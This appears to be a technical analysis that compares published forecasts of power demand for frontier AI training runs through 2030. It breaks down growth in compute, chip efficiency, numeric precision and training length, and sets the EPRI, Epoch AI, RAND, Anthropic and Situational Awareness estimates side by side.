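DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provided a prominent test in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3, the base of its reasoning model R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and produced a stronger model than GPT-4. The largest runs did not shrink afterward, as they should have if developers had used the saving to reduce power. xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1 with roughly 150 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and Astra used about 270 times. xAI had already built much of its cluster before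 R1 appeared, so Grok 4 shows only that more efficient methods didn't stop larger runs.

Other developers have used better methods to train smaller models. Nesov estimates in his reply to backslashN that new methods in 2026 made pre-training about three times as efficient, so that a model as good as Fable 5.0 would need 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶. The smaller run would need about 45 MW if it took 100 days on H100s with 16-bit numbers, which is less than a third of the peak power of Grok 3's cluster. Many Claude models of 2026 probably needed even less. Anthropic's spending on compute has still grown 4x a year, so its total demand for power is rising quickly even though better algorithms make it possible for any one run to use little of it.

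### When growth might slow

Forecasters expect growth to slow for different reasons, and few give a new rate. AI Futures Project said in February 2026 that it expected a slowdown, while Epoch AI said in September 2025 that it expected a return to the old trend, "though perhaps not for long". The rates below therefore come from combining each forecast with figures given earlier.

Frontier language model training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to stop getting longer around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029, because runs of more than about nine months are no longer worthwhile. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from 4.2x to 3.0x unless developers added chips faster.

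The argument about cautious investors implies a similar rate. If each cluster costs ten times as much as the previous one, takes four to five years to open, and is ordered only when the previous one opens, a developer's spending grows 1.6 to 1.8x a year. Compute has grown 4.2x a year and cost 2.4x, which implies that compute per dollar has improved 1.75x a year. If that continues, compute will grow 2.8 to 3.1x a year.

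Chip supply also suggests that growth will fall below fourfold a year. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in total capacity will fall towards 2.5x a year. If the largest training run also used a constant share of total capacity and lasted 15% longer each year, its compute would grow 2.9x a year. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow sharply after 2027. Combined with his estimate of 1.35x a year from better chip designs, this means the computing power added each year would grow about 1.7x annually.

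*Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown so late that it would barely affect training compute in 2030. For that case, the table assumes that growth halves at the start of 2029. All the paths start from Astra's 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026. Those with a dated slowdown grow 4.2x a year until it begins, which is faster than training compute has grown recently.

| Assumption | Average growth to January 2030 | Largest run in January 2030 |
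|---|---|---|
| The 4.2x trend continues | 4.2x | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Growth halves after 2028 | 3.4x | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Runs stop getting longer in 2027 | 3.1x | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Developers wait for each cluster to open | 2.8x to 3.1x | 3 to 4 × 10²⁸ |
| The largest run grows with chip sales | 2.9x | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Chip production slows after 2027 | 2.4x | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Even if the trend continues unbroken, it reaches only about half of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI projected in 2024, because it now starts from a lower level. The two paths based on chip supply could be too low, since a developer with spare capacity can give one run a larger share of its chips. Most of the other paths grow at close to the 3.0x a year seen between GPT-4 and Astra. With the middle values for efficiency and training time in EPRI's white paper, if compute grows 3x a year, power grows about 1.8x a year instead of 2.6x.

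## How fast hardware efficiency and training time will grow

EPRI's white paper uses middle values of 42% annual growth in hardware efficiency and 15% annual growth in training time. The chips Nvidia is shipping in 2026 support the efficiency figure only if developers train with 8-bit numbers, because at 16-bit the chips perform no more computation per watt than the previous generation. The training-time assumption is easier to defend, since a run gains little from lasting much longer than 200 days.

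### Two trends in chip efficiency

EPRI's lower estimate of efficiency growth, 33% a year, is the average of two trends, 26% and 40%. The 26% trend comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 chips used in notable AI experiments between 2010 and 2023. Among the 43 chips with enough data, computing speed per watt doubled every 3.0 years. The 40% trend comes from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which reports a doubling every two years among leading chips. EPRI says this trend is based on nine widely used chips and has an interval of 30 to 60%.

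The two trends are based on different kinds of arithmetic. The 2023 study compared chips on 32-bit operations, for which it had by far the most data. But developers had largely moved to 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia had added tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. An H100 is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's L40 was the most efficient chip on the 32-bit measure, with about three times the H100's operations per watt, but developers chose the H100 for the largest runs.

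Rahman's 16-bit comparison is therefore closer to what frontier developers do, but nine chips are a small sample. Chips also become popular partly because they are efficient, so the trend may be steeper among popular chips than across the industry.

Other evidence mostly falls between the two. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the computing speed per watt of whole clusters rose 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. It gives the example that the B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is a rise of 32% a year. Efficiency rose faster with Google's TPU v6, which is 67% more efficient than a chip released just over a year earlier.

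Physical limits shouldn't constrain gains in energy efficiency by 2030. EPRI cites an estimate that processors' efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000, and at 30% a year even a factor of 50 would take 15 years. Progress could slow well before processors reach those limits. Computers' energy efficiency grew about 55% a year from 1950 to 2000, but has grown only about 30% a year since.

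### From the H100 to Rubin

The table uses Nvidia's ratings to compare successive chips in the same number format. It gives trillions of operations per second per watt of rated chip power, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros that chipmakers sometimes include in their headline speeds. Verda, a cloud provider, supplies the speeds for the B200 and the 16-bit speed for Blackwell Ultra.

| Chip | First shipments | Rated power | 16-bit | 8-bit |
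|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Late 2022 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| B200 | Late 2024 | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 W (reported) | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The B200 is about 59% more efficient than the H100 in both formats, or 26% a year over two years. EPRI puts the gain at 62%, slightly more than its own inputs give. The later Blackwell Ultra is less efficient in 8-bit, because Nvidia raised the maximum power from 1,200 watts in the rack version of Blackwell to 1,400 without increasing the 8-bit speed. Nvidia did increase the 4-bit speed by half and double the speed of a step in processing long texts, but both changes mainly help inference.

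According to Nvidia, its Rubin chip performs 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second but only 4 quadrillion 16-bit ones. Rubin performs 2.7 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the H100, which is growth of 28% a year over four years. It performs only 1.2 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as the H100, and about a quarter fewer than the B200.

Rubin's power rating is the least certain number in the table. Tom's Hardware attributes the 2,300-watt figure to the investment bank KeyBanc and says Nvidia had announced 1,800 watts. The article also reported faster memory than Nvidia now lists, so the final chip's power rating may differ too. At 1,800 watts, Rubin would match the B200's 16-bit performance per watt, and its 8-bit performance per watt would be 3.4 times the H100's, a gain of 36% a year.

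New chips also take time to replace older ones in the largest runs. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, so some of the largest runs of 2030 could still use Rubin.

### The switch to 8-bit numbers

Most of the models that EPRI considered in 2025 had been trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek had trained V3 with a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia had also trained a model in an 8-bit format. EPRI expects the switch to 8-bit training to double efficiency, and its higher figure for efficiency growth, 52% a year, spreads that doubling evenly over five years. But a developer gets the whole gain when it switches, and afterwards efficiency grows only as fast as the chips improve.

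On Rubin, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training much more than doubles the operations per watt. A developer that moves from 16-bit training on H100s to 8-bit training on Rubin gets 5.4 times as many operations per watt. EPRI's lower and higher figures imply gains of 4.2 and 8.1 times over five years, so this one change of chip and format would already exceed the lower scenario. But a developer already using 8-bit numbers on H100s would gain only 2.7 times, and one that stays with 16-bit numbers would gain almost nothing.

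In practice some calculations need the more precise 16-bit format, and Rubin runs these much more slowly than 8-bit ones. If a tenth of all operations stayed in 16 bits, an H100 would reach 91% of its full 8-bit speed, but Rubin would reach only 75%, because it would spend a third of its time on that tenth of the work. Rubin's gain over 16-bit training on H100s would fall from 5.4 times to about 4.

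Further cuts in precision will probably increase speed less than earlier ones did. In the 2023 data, chips were on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with 32-bit numbers, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Moving from 16 to 8 bits therefore multiplied speed by only about 1.6, and moving from 8 to 4 bits by about 1.4. Epoch AI concludes in its November overview that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, and that 8-bit and 4-bit formats leave little or no room to go lower.

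### Training with 4-bit numbers

Nvidia rates Rubin at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for training, twice its 8-bit speed. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, reduces rounding error by giving every block of 16 numbers a shared scaling factor. Nvidia says accuracy is often within about 1% of 8-bit results, but it presents this as a benefit for inference. Training in 4-bit is harder because rounding can erase the small adjustments through which a model learns.

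Nvidia also projects that Rubin could train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month using a quarter as many chips as its GB200 systems would need. Since each Rubin chip reportedly uses nearly twice as much power, the run would need about half as much power in total. Neither this projection nor the speed rating shows that a frontier model trained in 4 bits would be as good as one trained in 8.

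Even if the quality held up, Rubin would probably be less than twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. If a tenth of the operations again had to stay in 16 bits, it would average 19.7 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, about 1.5 times the 13.1 quadrillion it would average with 8-bit ones.

### When an operation is worth less

EPRI's higher scenario treats an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, although EPRI warns that lower precision could make training less effective or reduce utilisation. If an 8-bit operation contributed only 80% as much to training, switching to 8-bit would give a 1.6-fold gain instead of a twofold one, and annual growth would be 46% instead of 52%.

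A forecast could also count the speed-up from lower-precision numbers twice, once as a reason for faster growth in compute and again as a saving at a given level of compute. The historical record doesn't separate the two well, because developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers during the period that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers. Part of the past growth in training compute came from lower-precision operations.

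### Servers, cooling and idle chips

A chip's power rating covers only part of the power a cluster needs. EPRI allows about twice the rated power for each H100 and assumes this ratio won't change. Eliminating all the extra power would save as much as two to three years of normal progress in chip efficiency.

Nvidia's plans for Rubin suggest that the ratio is falling. Nvidia expects a 100 MW site to hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip, only 200 watts more than the chip's reported rating. This is possible only if the chips don't all draw their maximum power at once. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how Nvidia evens out a rack's demand, partly with components that store energy. Nvidia reported that this cuts peak power by 13% when training language models, and that with other measures up to 40% more chips can share the same power supply.

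If the 40,000 chips already include that 40%, the site would hold about 28,600 without it. Each would then need 3,500 watts, about 1.5 times the chip's rating, compared with 2.1 times for the H100. The whole site would deliver 5 to 7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, against 1.3 trillion for the H100 cluster. Efficiency would therefore grow 3.8 to 5.3 times in four years, or 40 to 52% a year, well above the 28% for the chip alone. These are design figures from the company selling the equipment, and actual sites may not achieve them. They do show that peak power can fall even if the energy per operation doesn't.

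Cooling offers less room for further savings. According to figures cited by EPRI, the industry-wide ratio of total power to computing power fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, and large AI data centres are typically already below 1.3. Even the less efficient operators could therefore save at most about 20% of their power. Nvidia designed Rubin racks for cooling water at 45°C, which is hot enough that a site can often release the heat outdoors without refrigeration. That should help most in summer, when cooling adds most to a site's peak power demand.

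Utilisation, at 30 to 40%, has the most room to improve in theory, but it could also fall, because chips calculate faster than memory can supply them with data. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only about every four. An H100 can perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, and Rubin about 910, so Rubin needs to reuse each byte more often to avoid sitting idle. Larger clusters also lose more time to communication and breakdowns. Nvidia has made some progress on breakdowns. Rubin chips can run health checks during a job, whereas earlier checks took a server out of use for hours.

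### How runs became longer

Training runs have grown longer by 26% a year since 2010 among notable models and by about 50% a year since 2018 among frontier models. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of 40% a year, based on a sample of 38. It attributes about a third of the increase in training scale since 2018 to longer runs.

Most of the largest training runs have taken around 100 days, although Grok 3 may have taken about 120. The longest run EPRI found among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, which took 180 days. If training time grew 26% a year from 100 days in 2025, it would reach 318 days in 2030. If it grew 50% a year, it would exceed two years.

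### Why a later start can win

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why runs can't keep getting longer. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget that wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting early gives the chips more time to work. Starting later lets the developer buy better chips and use better algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on the deadline yields effective compute proportional to

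**L × e^(−gL)**

which is greatest when L = 1/g. A longer run falls behind one that starts later and finishes on the same day.

Under their 2022 estimates, the best length for a training run would be 3.6 years if only chips improved. Including improvements in algorithms raises g to 0.82 a year and shortens the best length to 1.2 years, which is the source of the often-quoted limit of 14 to 15 months. If the developer's budget is also growing, waiting to start becomes more attractive, and the best length falls to 6.5 months. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer spends its growing budget on extra chips during the run. The best length in that case is 10.2 months.

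The limit on training time depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, and the 2022 estimate of that rate came from image recognition. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation, assuming that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips offer 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The best training length fell to 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The formula also shows how much a developer loses by stopping short of the limit.

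| Length of run | Share of maximum, 2022 rates | Share of maximum, 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 49% | 71% |
| 200 days | 78% | 97% |
| 300 days | 93% | 99% |
| 365 days | 98% | 94% |

At the 2025 rates, extending a training run from 100 to 200 days gives 36% more effective compute, but another 100 days adds only 2%. A developer therefore has little reason to train for much longer than 200 days, even though the formal limit is longer.

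Developers don't seem to choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a paper from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the theory on 95 runs. The chips were two and a half years old on average, so most developers weren't timing their runs to get the newest hardware. New chips arrive only every one to two years, so waiting a few months often brings no improvement. Companies also keep their chips after a run ends, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the theory implies.

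The study nevertheless found the limits plausible, because the longest run in its data lasted six months. An Epoch AI researcher who later commented on the study still expected runs to last at most about a year, but wrote that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. That loss could be large, because leading developers were releasing new models every couple of months in 2024 and early 2025.

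EPRI assumes that training runs will lengthen by 10 to 20% a year, which would bring them to between 161 and 249 days by 2030. At the 2025 rates, runs in that range get at least 90% of the maximum effective compute, so slower growth in run length is consistent with both the theory and the pressure to release early. The bigger uncertainty is whether runs will lengthen at all.

### Run lengths in 2026

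The lengths above come from models released by early 2025, but the reported details of GPT-6 Astra allow a rough estimate for a more recent run. OpenAI had planned to fill the Texas site where it pre-trained the model with Blackwell chips. If 100,000 of them, each rated at 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, achieved 40% utilisation, the estimated 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take

9 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 10 million seconds

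or 116 days. With 8-bit numbers and 35% utilisation it would take 66 days, and more chips would shorten either figure. The compute estimate is rough, but it gives no sign that the largest runs have become longer since Grok 3.

Reinforcement learning makes the length of a run harder to define. A developer can keep training the same base model for months and release improved versions along the way, so there may be no single date when training ends. The effect on peak power depends on the schedule. If a developer spends 100 days on pre-training and then 100 on reinforcement learning with the same chips, it doubles the compute without raising peak power. If it wants to finish both in 100 days, it needs twice as many chips. EPRI points out that reinforcement learning may use different clusters from pre-training and could be easier to spread over several sites, so the power at any one site could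 be lower still.

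## Which assumptions produce the spread

Published forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of 25, from 4 GW for the largest training run to 100 GW for the largest cluster. With a central case of 9 GW between them, that factor splits into three smaller ones:

2.2 × 4.9 × 2.3 ≈ 25

The factor of 2.2 arises because growth is slower at the bottom of EPRI's range than in the central case. The factor of 4.9 is the gap in 2026 between the central case and the cluster forecast in Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. This gap exists largely because a cluster is bigger than the training run it hosts. The factor of 2.3 comes from the faster growth that the cluster forecast assumes from 2026 to 2030. On a logarithmic scale, the factor of 4.9 accounts for half of the spread.

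### The forecasts side by side

The table groups the forecasts by what they measure. "Fleet" means all the AI data centres in a country or the world, as in the 327 GW that RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) gives for 2030. A dagger (†) marks a number calculated from published figures, and a dash means the forecaster gave no figure.

| Forecast | Made | Object | Starting level | Growth per year | 2028 | 2030 |
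|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* | 2024 | Run | 35 MW, Dec 2023 | 2.2x | 1 GW | 4.2 GW† |
| Epoch AI, feasibility study | Aug 2024 | Run | 27 MW, 2024 | 2.4x† | 1.0 GW† | 6 GW |
| RAND | Jan 2025 | Run at one location | 44 MW, 2025† | 2.8x† | Up to 1 GW | 8 GW |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | Run on networked clusters | 5 GW, 2027 | – | – | – |
| Dean | Apr 2025 | Run | 0.25 GW, early 2025† | 2.1x, to 2027† | 1.8 GW† | 17 GW† |
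| Anthropic | Jul 2025 | Run in one data centre | 2 GW, 2027 | 2.5x† | 5 GW | 20 GW† |
| EPRI | Aug 2025 | Run | 80 MW, Jan 2025 | 2.2x to 2.9x | 1 to 2 GW | 4 to 16 GW |
| Situational Awareness | Jun 2024 | Cluster | 10 MW, 2022 | 3.2x | 10 GW | 100 GW |
| Institute for Progress (5 GW within five years) | Oct 2024 | Cluster | 27 MW, 2024† | 2.9x† | 2.0 GW† | 18 GW† |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Apr 2025 | Cluster on one campus | 300 MW, Mar 2025 | 2.0x | 2 GW | 9 GW |
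| EPRI, from company plans | Aug 2025 | Site | 1 GW, 2026–27 | – | – | 2 to 5 GW |
| Epoch AI, largest planned site | Nov 2026 | Site, IT power | 1.2 GW, Nov 2026 | 1.5x† | 2.3 GW | 4.4 GW† |
| Dean | Apr 2025 | One company | – | – | 10 GW (Dec 2027) | – |
| Anthropic | Jul 2025 | US fleet | – | – | At least 50 GW | – |
| EPRI | Aug 2025 | US fleet | 5 GW, 2025 | 1.6x† | 20 GW† | More than 50 GW |
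| RAND | Jan 2025 | World fleet | 10.7 GW, Jan 2025 | 1.8x† | 117 GW | 327 GW |

The published forecasts for a single run in 2030 are all between 4 and 16 GW. Extending Anthropic's figures to the start of 2030 raises the top of that range only to 20 GW. The only figure far above this range, 100 GW, is for a cluster rather than a single run.

Forecasters have sometimes compared figures for different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares its 9 GW for a cluster with Epoch AI's 6 GW and RAND's 8 GW for training runs. Similar figures would mean that training runs had grown to use about as much power as the clusters.

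### Changing one input at a time

The central case starts at 80 MW in January 2025 and uses the middle of each of EPRI's ranges: compute growth of 4.2x a year, efficiency growth of 42% and runs that lengthen by 15%. Power then grows by

4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) = 2.57x a year

and after five years the largest run draws

80 MW × 2.57⁵ ≈ 9.0 GW

This is slightly below the 9.5 GW on EPRI's median path because EPRI rounds the growth factor to 2.6x. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their central values.

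| Input | Range | Power in 2030 | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 3.6x to 4.9x | 4.2 to 19.5 GW | 4.7 |
| Efficiency growth | 52% to 33% | 6.4 to 12.5 GW | 1.9 |
| Growth in training time | 20% to 10% | 7.3 to 11.2 GW | 1.5 |
| Starting level | 80 to 150 MW | 9.0 to 16.9 GW | 1.9 |
| Date | Start to end of 2030 | 9.0 to 23 GW | 2.6 |

At the low end of the compute range, for example, power grows by a factor of 3.6 ÷ 1.633 = 2.20, and 80 MW × 2.20⁵ gives 4.2 GW.

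Compute growth contributes most to the spread, but only because its range is the widest. The formula gives the three growth factors equal weight. Raising the compute factor by a tenth, from 4.2x to 4.62x, multiplies the 2030 figure by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. Reducing either of the other two factors by a tenth has nearly the same effect. Raising the starting power by a tenth raises the 2030 figure by only a tenth.

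EPRI's central case varies 5.4-fold depending on how quickly training runs lengthen, a wider range than the one for compute. It would rise to 18 GW if runs stopped getting longer, and fall to 3.4 GW, with runs of almost 18 months, if they kept lengthening by 40% a year. Training time looks unimportant only because EPRI expects its growth to slow.

Efficiency could matter even more. If it doesn't improve, as Aschenbrenner assumed, the central case reaches 52 GW. Compute growth of 3.0x a year, roughly the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, gives only 1.7 GW.

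Setting every growth factor to the low-power end of EPRI's range gives 2.4 GW, while setting them all to the high-power end and starting from Grok 3's 150 MW gives 63 GW. Even the high-power combination wouldn't reach 100 GW until May 2030, so no values within EPRI's ranges reproduce the 100 GW that Situational Awareness gives for the start of that year.

### A later starting point

A forecast made now could start from 2026 instead of 2025, but the newer data are poor. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's model database to chart the record power draw for a single training run. In August 2026 the record was still only a little over 100 MW, about twenty times the power used for GPT-3 in 2020. In the central case, it would have been about 360 MW by then.

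If the true record were 110 MW in August 2026, the central growth rate would lead to 2.7 GW at the start of 2030. But developers have stopped publishing the information needed to estimate power, and the record may look flat only because of that. Astra's run is a better starting point. The earlier estimate of 230 MW, which assumes H100s and 8-bit numbers, is 58% of the 400 MW that the central case gives for September 2026. Starting from 230 MW at the same growth rate lowers the 2030 figure from 9.0 to 5.2 GW.

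This correction is almost as large as the one from choosing Grok 3 instead of the trend line, but in the opposite direction. The largest known run was well above the trend in early 2025 and probably below it in 2026. The central case passes between the two.

### Starting level and growth

The gap between two forecasts in a later year is the gap in an earlier year multiplied by the effect of different growth in between:

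**later gap = earlier gap × (growth of first ÷ growth of second)^years**

Each row of the table shows a forecast divided by the central case. A value above 1 means the forecast is higher, or grows faster, than the central case.

| Forecast | Period | Gap at first date | Effect of growth | Gap at second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Start of 2026 to start of 2030 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 11 |
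| Anthropic, July 2025 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| RAND | Start of 2028 to start of 2030 | 0.73 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | March 2025 to June 2030 | 3.1 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

Anthropic's forecast is higher than the central case because it reaches each power level sooner, by ten or eleven months if its dates mean the middle of the year. Differences in growth rate explain almost none of the gap. If 5 GW "in 2028" means January, Anthropic's forecast is more than 16 months ahead of the central case and 3.7 times as high. If it means December, the forecast is less than five months ahead and 1.4 times as high.

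Anthropic's July projection of 2 GW in mid-2027 requires growth of 2.8x a year from Grok 3's 150 MW in early 2025, which is within EPRI's range. Its March projection of 5 GW by 2027 would need 4.1x a year over the same period. EPRI wrote that the March projection would be much faster than the historical trend and that Anthropic had given no concrete plan for building such a cluster. Measured by growth rate, the July revision moved Anthropic's projection from well outside the range of trend forecasts to just inside it.

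Situational Awareness forecasts a 1 GW cluster at the start of 2026, when the training run in the central case draws 206 MW. Over the next four years the cluster grows 100-fold and the central run 44-fold, which widens the gap by a further factor of 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the 2030 gap therefore already existed in 2026.

That factor of 2.3 hides much larger differences that partly cancel:

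(3.16 ÷ 4.2)⁴ × 1.42⁴ × 1.15⁴ ≈ 0.32 × 4.1 × 1.7 ≈ 2.3

Situational Awareness assumes that compute grows 3.2x a year, compared with 4.2x in the central case. This difference alone would cut its 2030 cluster forecast to a third of the central one. But it also holds power per H100-equivalent constant, which raises the forecast fourfold, and omits the power the central case saves through longer training runs, which raises it by a further factor of 1.7. Correcting only the compute growth would give a cluster of more than 300 GW in 2030.

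Aschenbrenner counted forward from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, so strictly speaking his two-year steps end in August 2030. The central case reaches 16 GW by then, which narrows the gap from elevenfold to about sixfold.

**RAND.** The 8 GW forecast is close to the central case because a lower level in 2028 and faster growth afterwards nearly cancel.

The forecast in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* starts three times as high as the central case and ends a third lower. The training run in the central case overtakes the largest single-campus cluster sometime in 2029. After that, the two forecasts can both be right only if developers spread their runs over several campuses.

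EPRI checked its growth rate against the same cluster data and found a lower rate. The power of leading clusters had grown 1.95x a year when measured directly, or 1.88x when calculated from computing speed and efficiency. Starting from 80 MW, those rates lead to a run of only about 2 GW in 2030. EPRI prefers its faster rate partly because some of the machines in the data were built for scientific research, which is a reason to doubt the historical measurement. Its other reason, that developers who can no longer lengthen their runs might expand clusters faster than before, is a prediction and doesn't cast doubt on that measurement.

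### How uncertain growth is even for buildings

Better measurements wouldn't remove the disagreement about growth, because there are so few data points. Analysts can already see data centres from above, but Epoch AI had only six records for the largest site from which to estimate growth of 2.3x a year, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. The 90% confidence interval is 1.9x to 2.7x a year. Growth at those rates from Colossus 2's 1.25 GW in late November 2026 would put the largest site at 9 to 27 GW of IT power at the start of 2030.

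The analysts varied the dates and sizes of the six records 10,000 times, refitting the line each time, to see how much measurement errors could affect the result. The estimated growth rate ranged from 1.5x to 2.9x. At the slow end, all of the largest planned sites would be consistent with the trend. At 2.3x, the three sites that Epoch AI expects to set records in 2028 have only about half the predicted power.

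Epoch AI's best fit to past and planned records together had a break where the planned records begin, after which growth fell to 1.5x a year. Epoch considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because it comes from five projected points. EPRI had reached a similar view in August 2025, before most of these sites existed, from company plans that suggested faster growth at first and possibly slower growth after 2027.

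### One run under different definitions

The definition can change a forecast more than most inputs do. The next table shows the central-case run as different forecasters would report it.

| What the figure measures | Power |
|---|---|
| Peak facility power of the run, start of 2030 | 9.0 GW |
| IT power only | 6.4 to 7.5 GW |
| Average draw, at 80% of peak | 7.2 GW |
| A run on the same path at the end of 2030 | 23 GW |
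| The company's total capacity, if the run uses 18% of it | 50 GW |
| The largest cluster, if the run uses a tenth to a half of it | 18 to 90 GW |
| All training worldwide, averaged over the year | 25 GW |

The company row uses the share that Dean's figures imply for the last run in *AI 2027*. The last row uses a forecast cited by EPRI, in which all training runs in 2030 together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. A 200-day run at 9.0 GW averages 4.9 GW over a year. Five times that is 25 GW, assuming the other runs use equally efficient hardware.

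The cluster row, which nearly reaches 100 GW, matters most to the overall spread. From 2019 to 2025, the largest run needed only a tenth of the largest cluster's speed. If that ratio still held, forecasts of a 9 GW run and a 90 GW cluster would be consistent with each other. The ratio was probably close to that in late 2026, when Colossus 2 could draw about 1.7 GW and Astra's run needed perhaps 0.23 GW.

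However, a cluster ten times as large as its biggest training run is easier to imagine at 1 GW than at 90 GW. Companies now use the spare capacity to serve customers and run experiments. In 2030 it would be about 80 GW at a single company, more than EPRI's central projection for all AI in the United States. The ratio of cluster size to run size would probably have to shrink long before then, either because runs used a larger share of each cluster or because clusters grew more slowly.

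### Inputs that move together

Changing one input at a time assumes that the others stay fixed, but they may not if developers use efficiency gains to run larger training runs. If every gain were used this way, raising efficiency growth from 42% to 52% a year would raise compute growth from 4.2x to 4.5x a year and leave power growth at 2.57x. The efficiency row in the first calculation would then have a single value, 9.0 GW, instead of a range.

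EPRI thinks this is most likely if a power shortage limits the size of training runs, but it cites developers' near-term construction plans as some evidence that it doesn't. If it did, forecasters would have to start from the available power, as Epoch AI did in part of its 2024 study.

The ranges behind EPRI's simulation show how much this matters. With independent inputs, the middle 80% of outcomes around the central case runs from about 5 to 18 GW. If high compute growth always came with high efficiency growth, the two would partly cancel, and the uncertainty in the logarithm of yearly power growth would fall from 0.106 to

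√((0.094 − 0.041)² + 0.026²) ≈ 0.059

The range for 2030 would narrow to between 6 and 13 GW if high compute growth always came with high efficiency growth, and widen to between 4 and 22 GW if it always came with low efficiency growth. Neither extreme is realistic, but a developer with a fixed power supply would behave more like the first.

Training time also affects how fast clusters need to grow. The 9 GW forecast in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* does not account for a change in how fast training runs lengthen. If they keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, the largest runs would last about 16 months in 2030. If runs were shorter than that, clusters would have to grow faster to keep training compute on trend.

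### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the forecasts' conditions rather than their quantities. RAND's and EPRI's forecasts assume that training compute stays on trend, while Anthropic's 5 GW forecast assumes that the United States removes obstacles to new power supply, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong.

A delay can reverse which forecast is higher. Anthropic's forecast of a 5 GW training run in mid-2028 is 2.3 times the central case for that date. Anthropic reported that other experts expected a run of this size as late as 2030. If power shortages delayed the run to mid-2030, it would be about a third of the 14 GW that the central case gives for that date.

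Government action could also move the schedule forward. Epoch AI has estimated that by the end of 2027 a national AI project could reach the training compute that Epoch had previously considered possible by the end of the decade. The project would cost less per year, as a share of the economy, than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Pooling the country's existing computing under one organisation would alone bring scaling forward by about a year. At the central growth rate, power grows by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which is a larger difference than EPRI's full range for hardware efficiency produces over five years.
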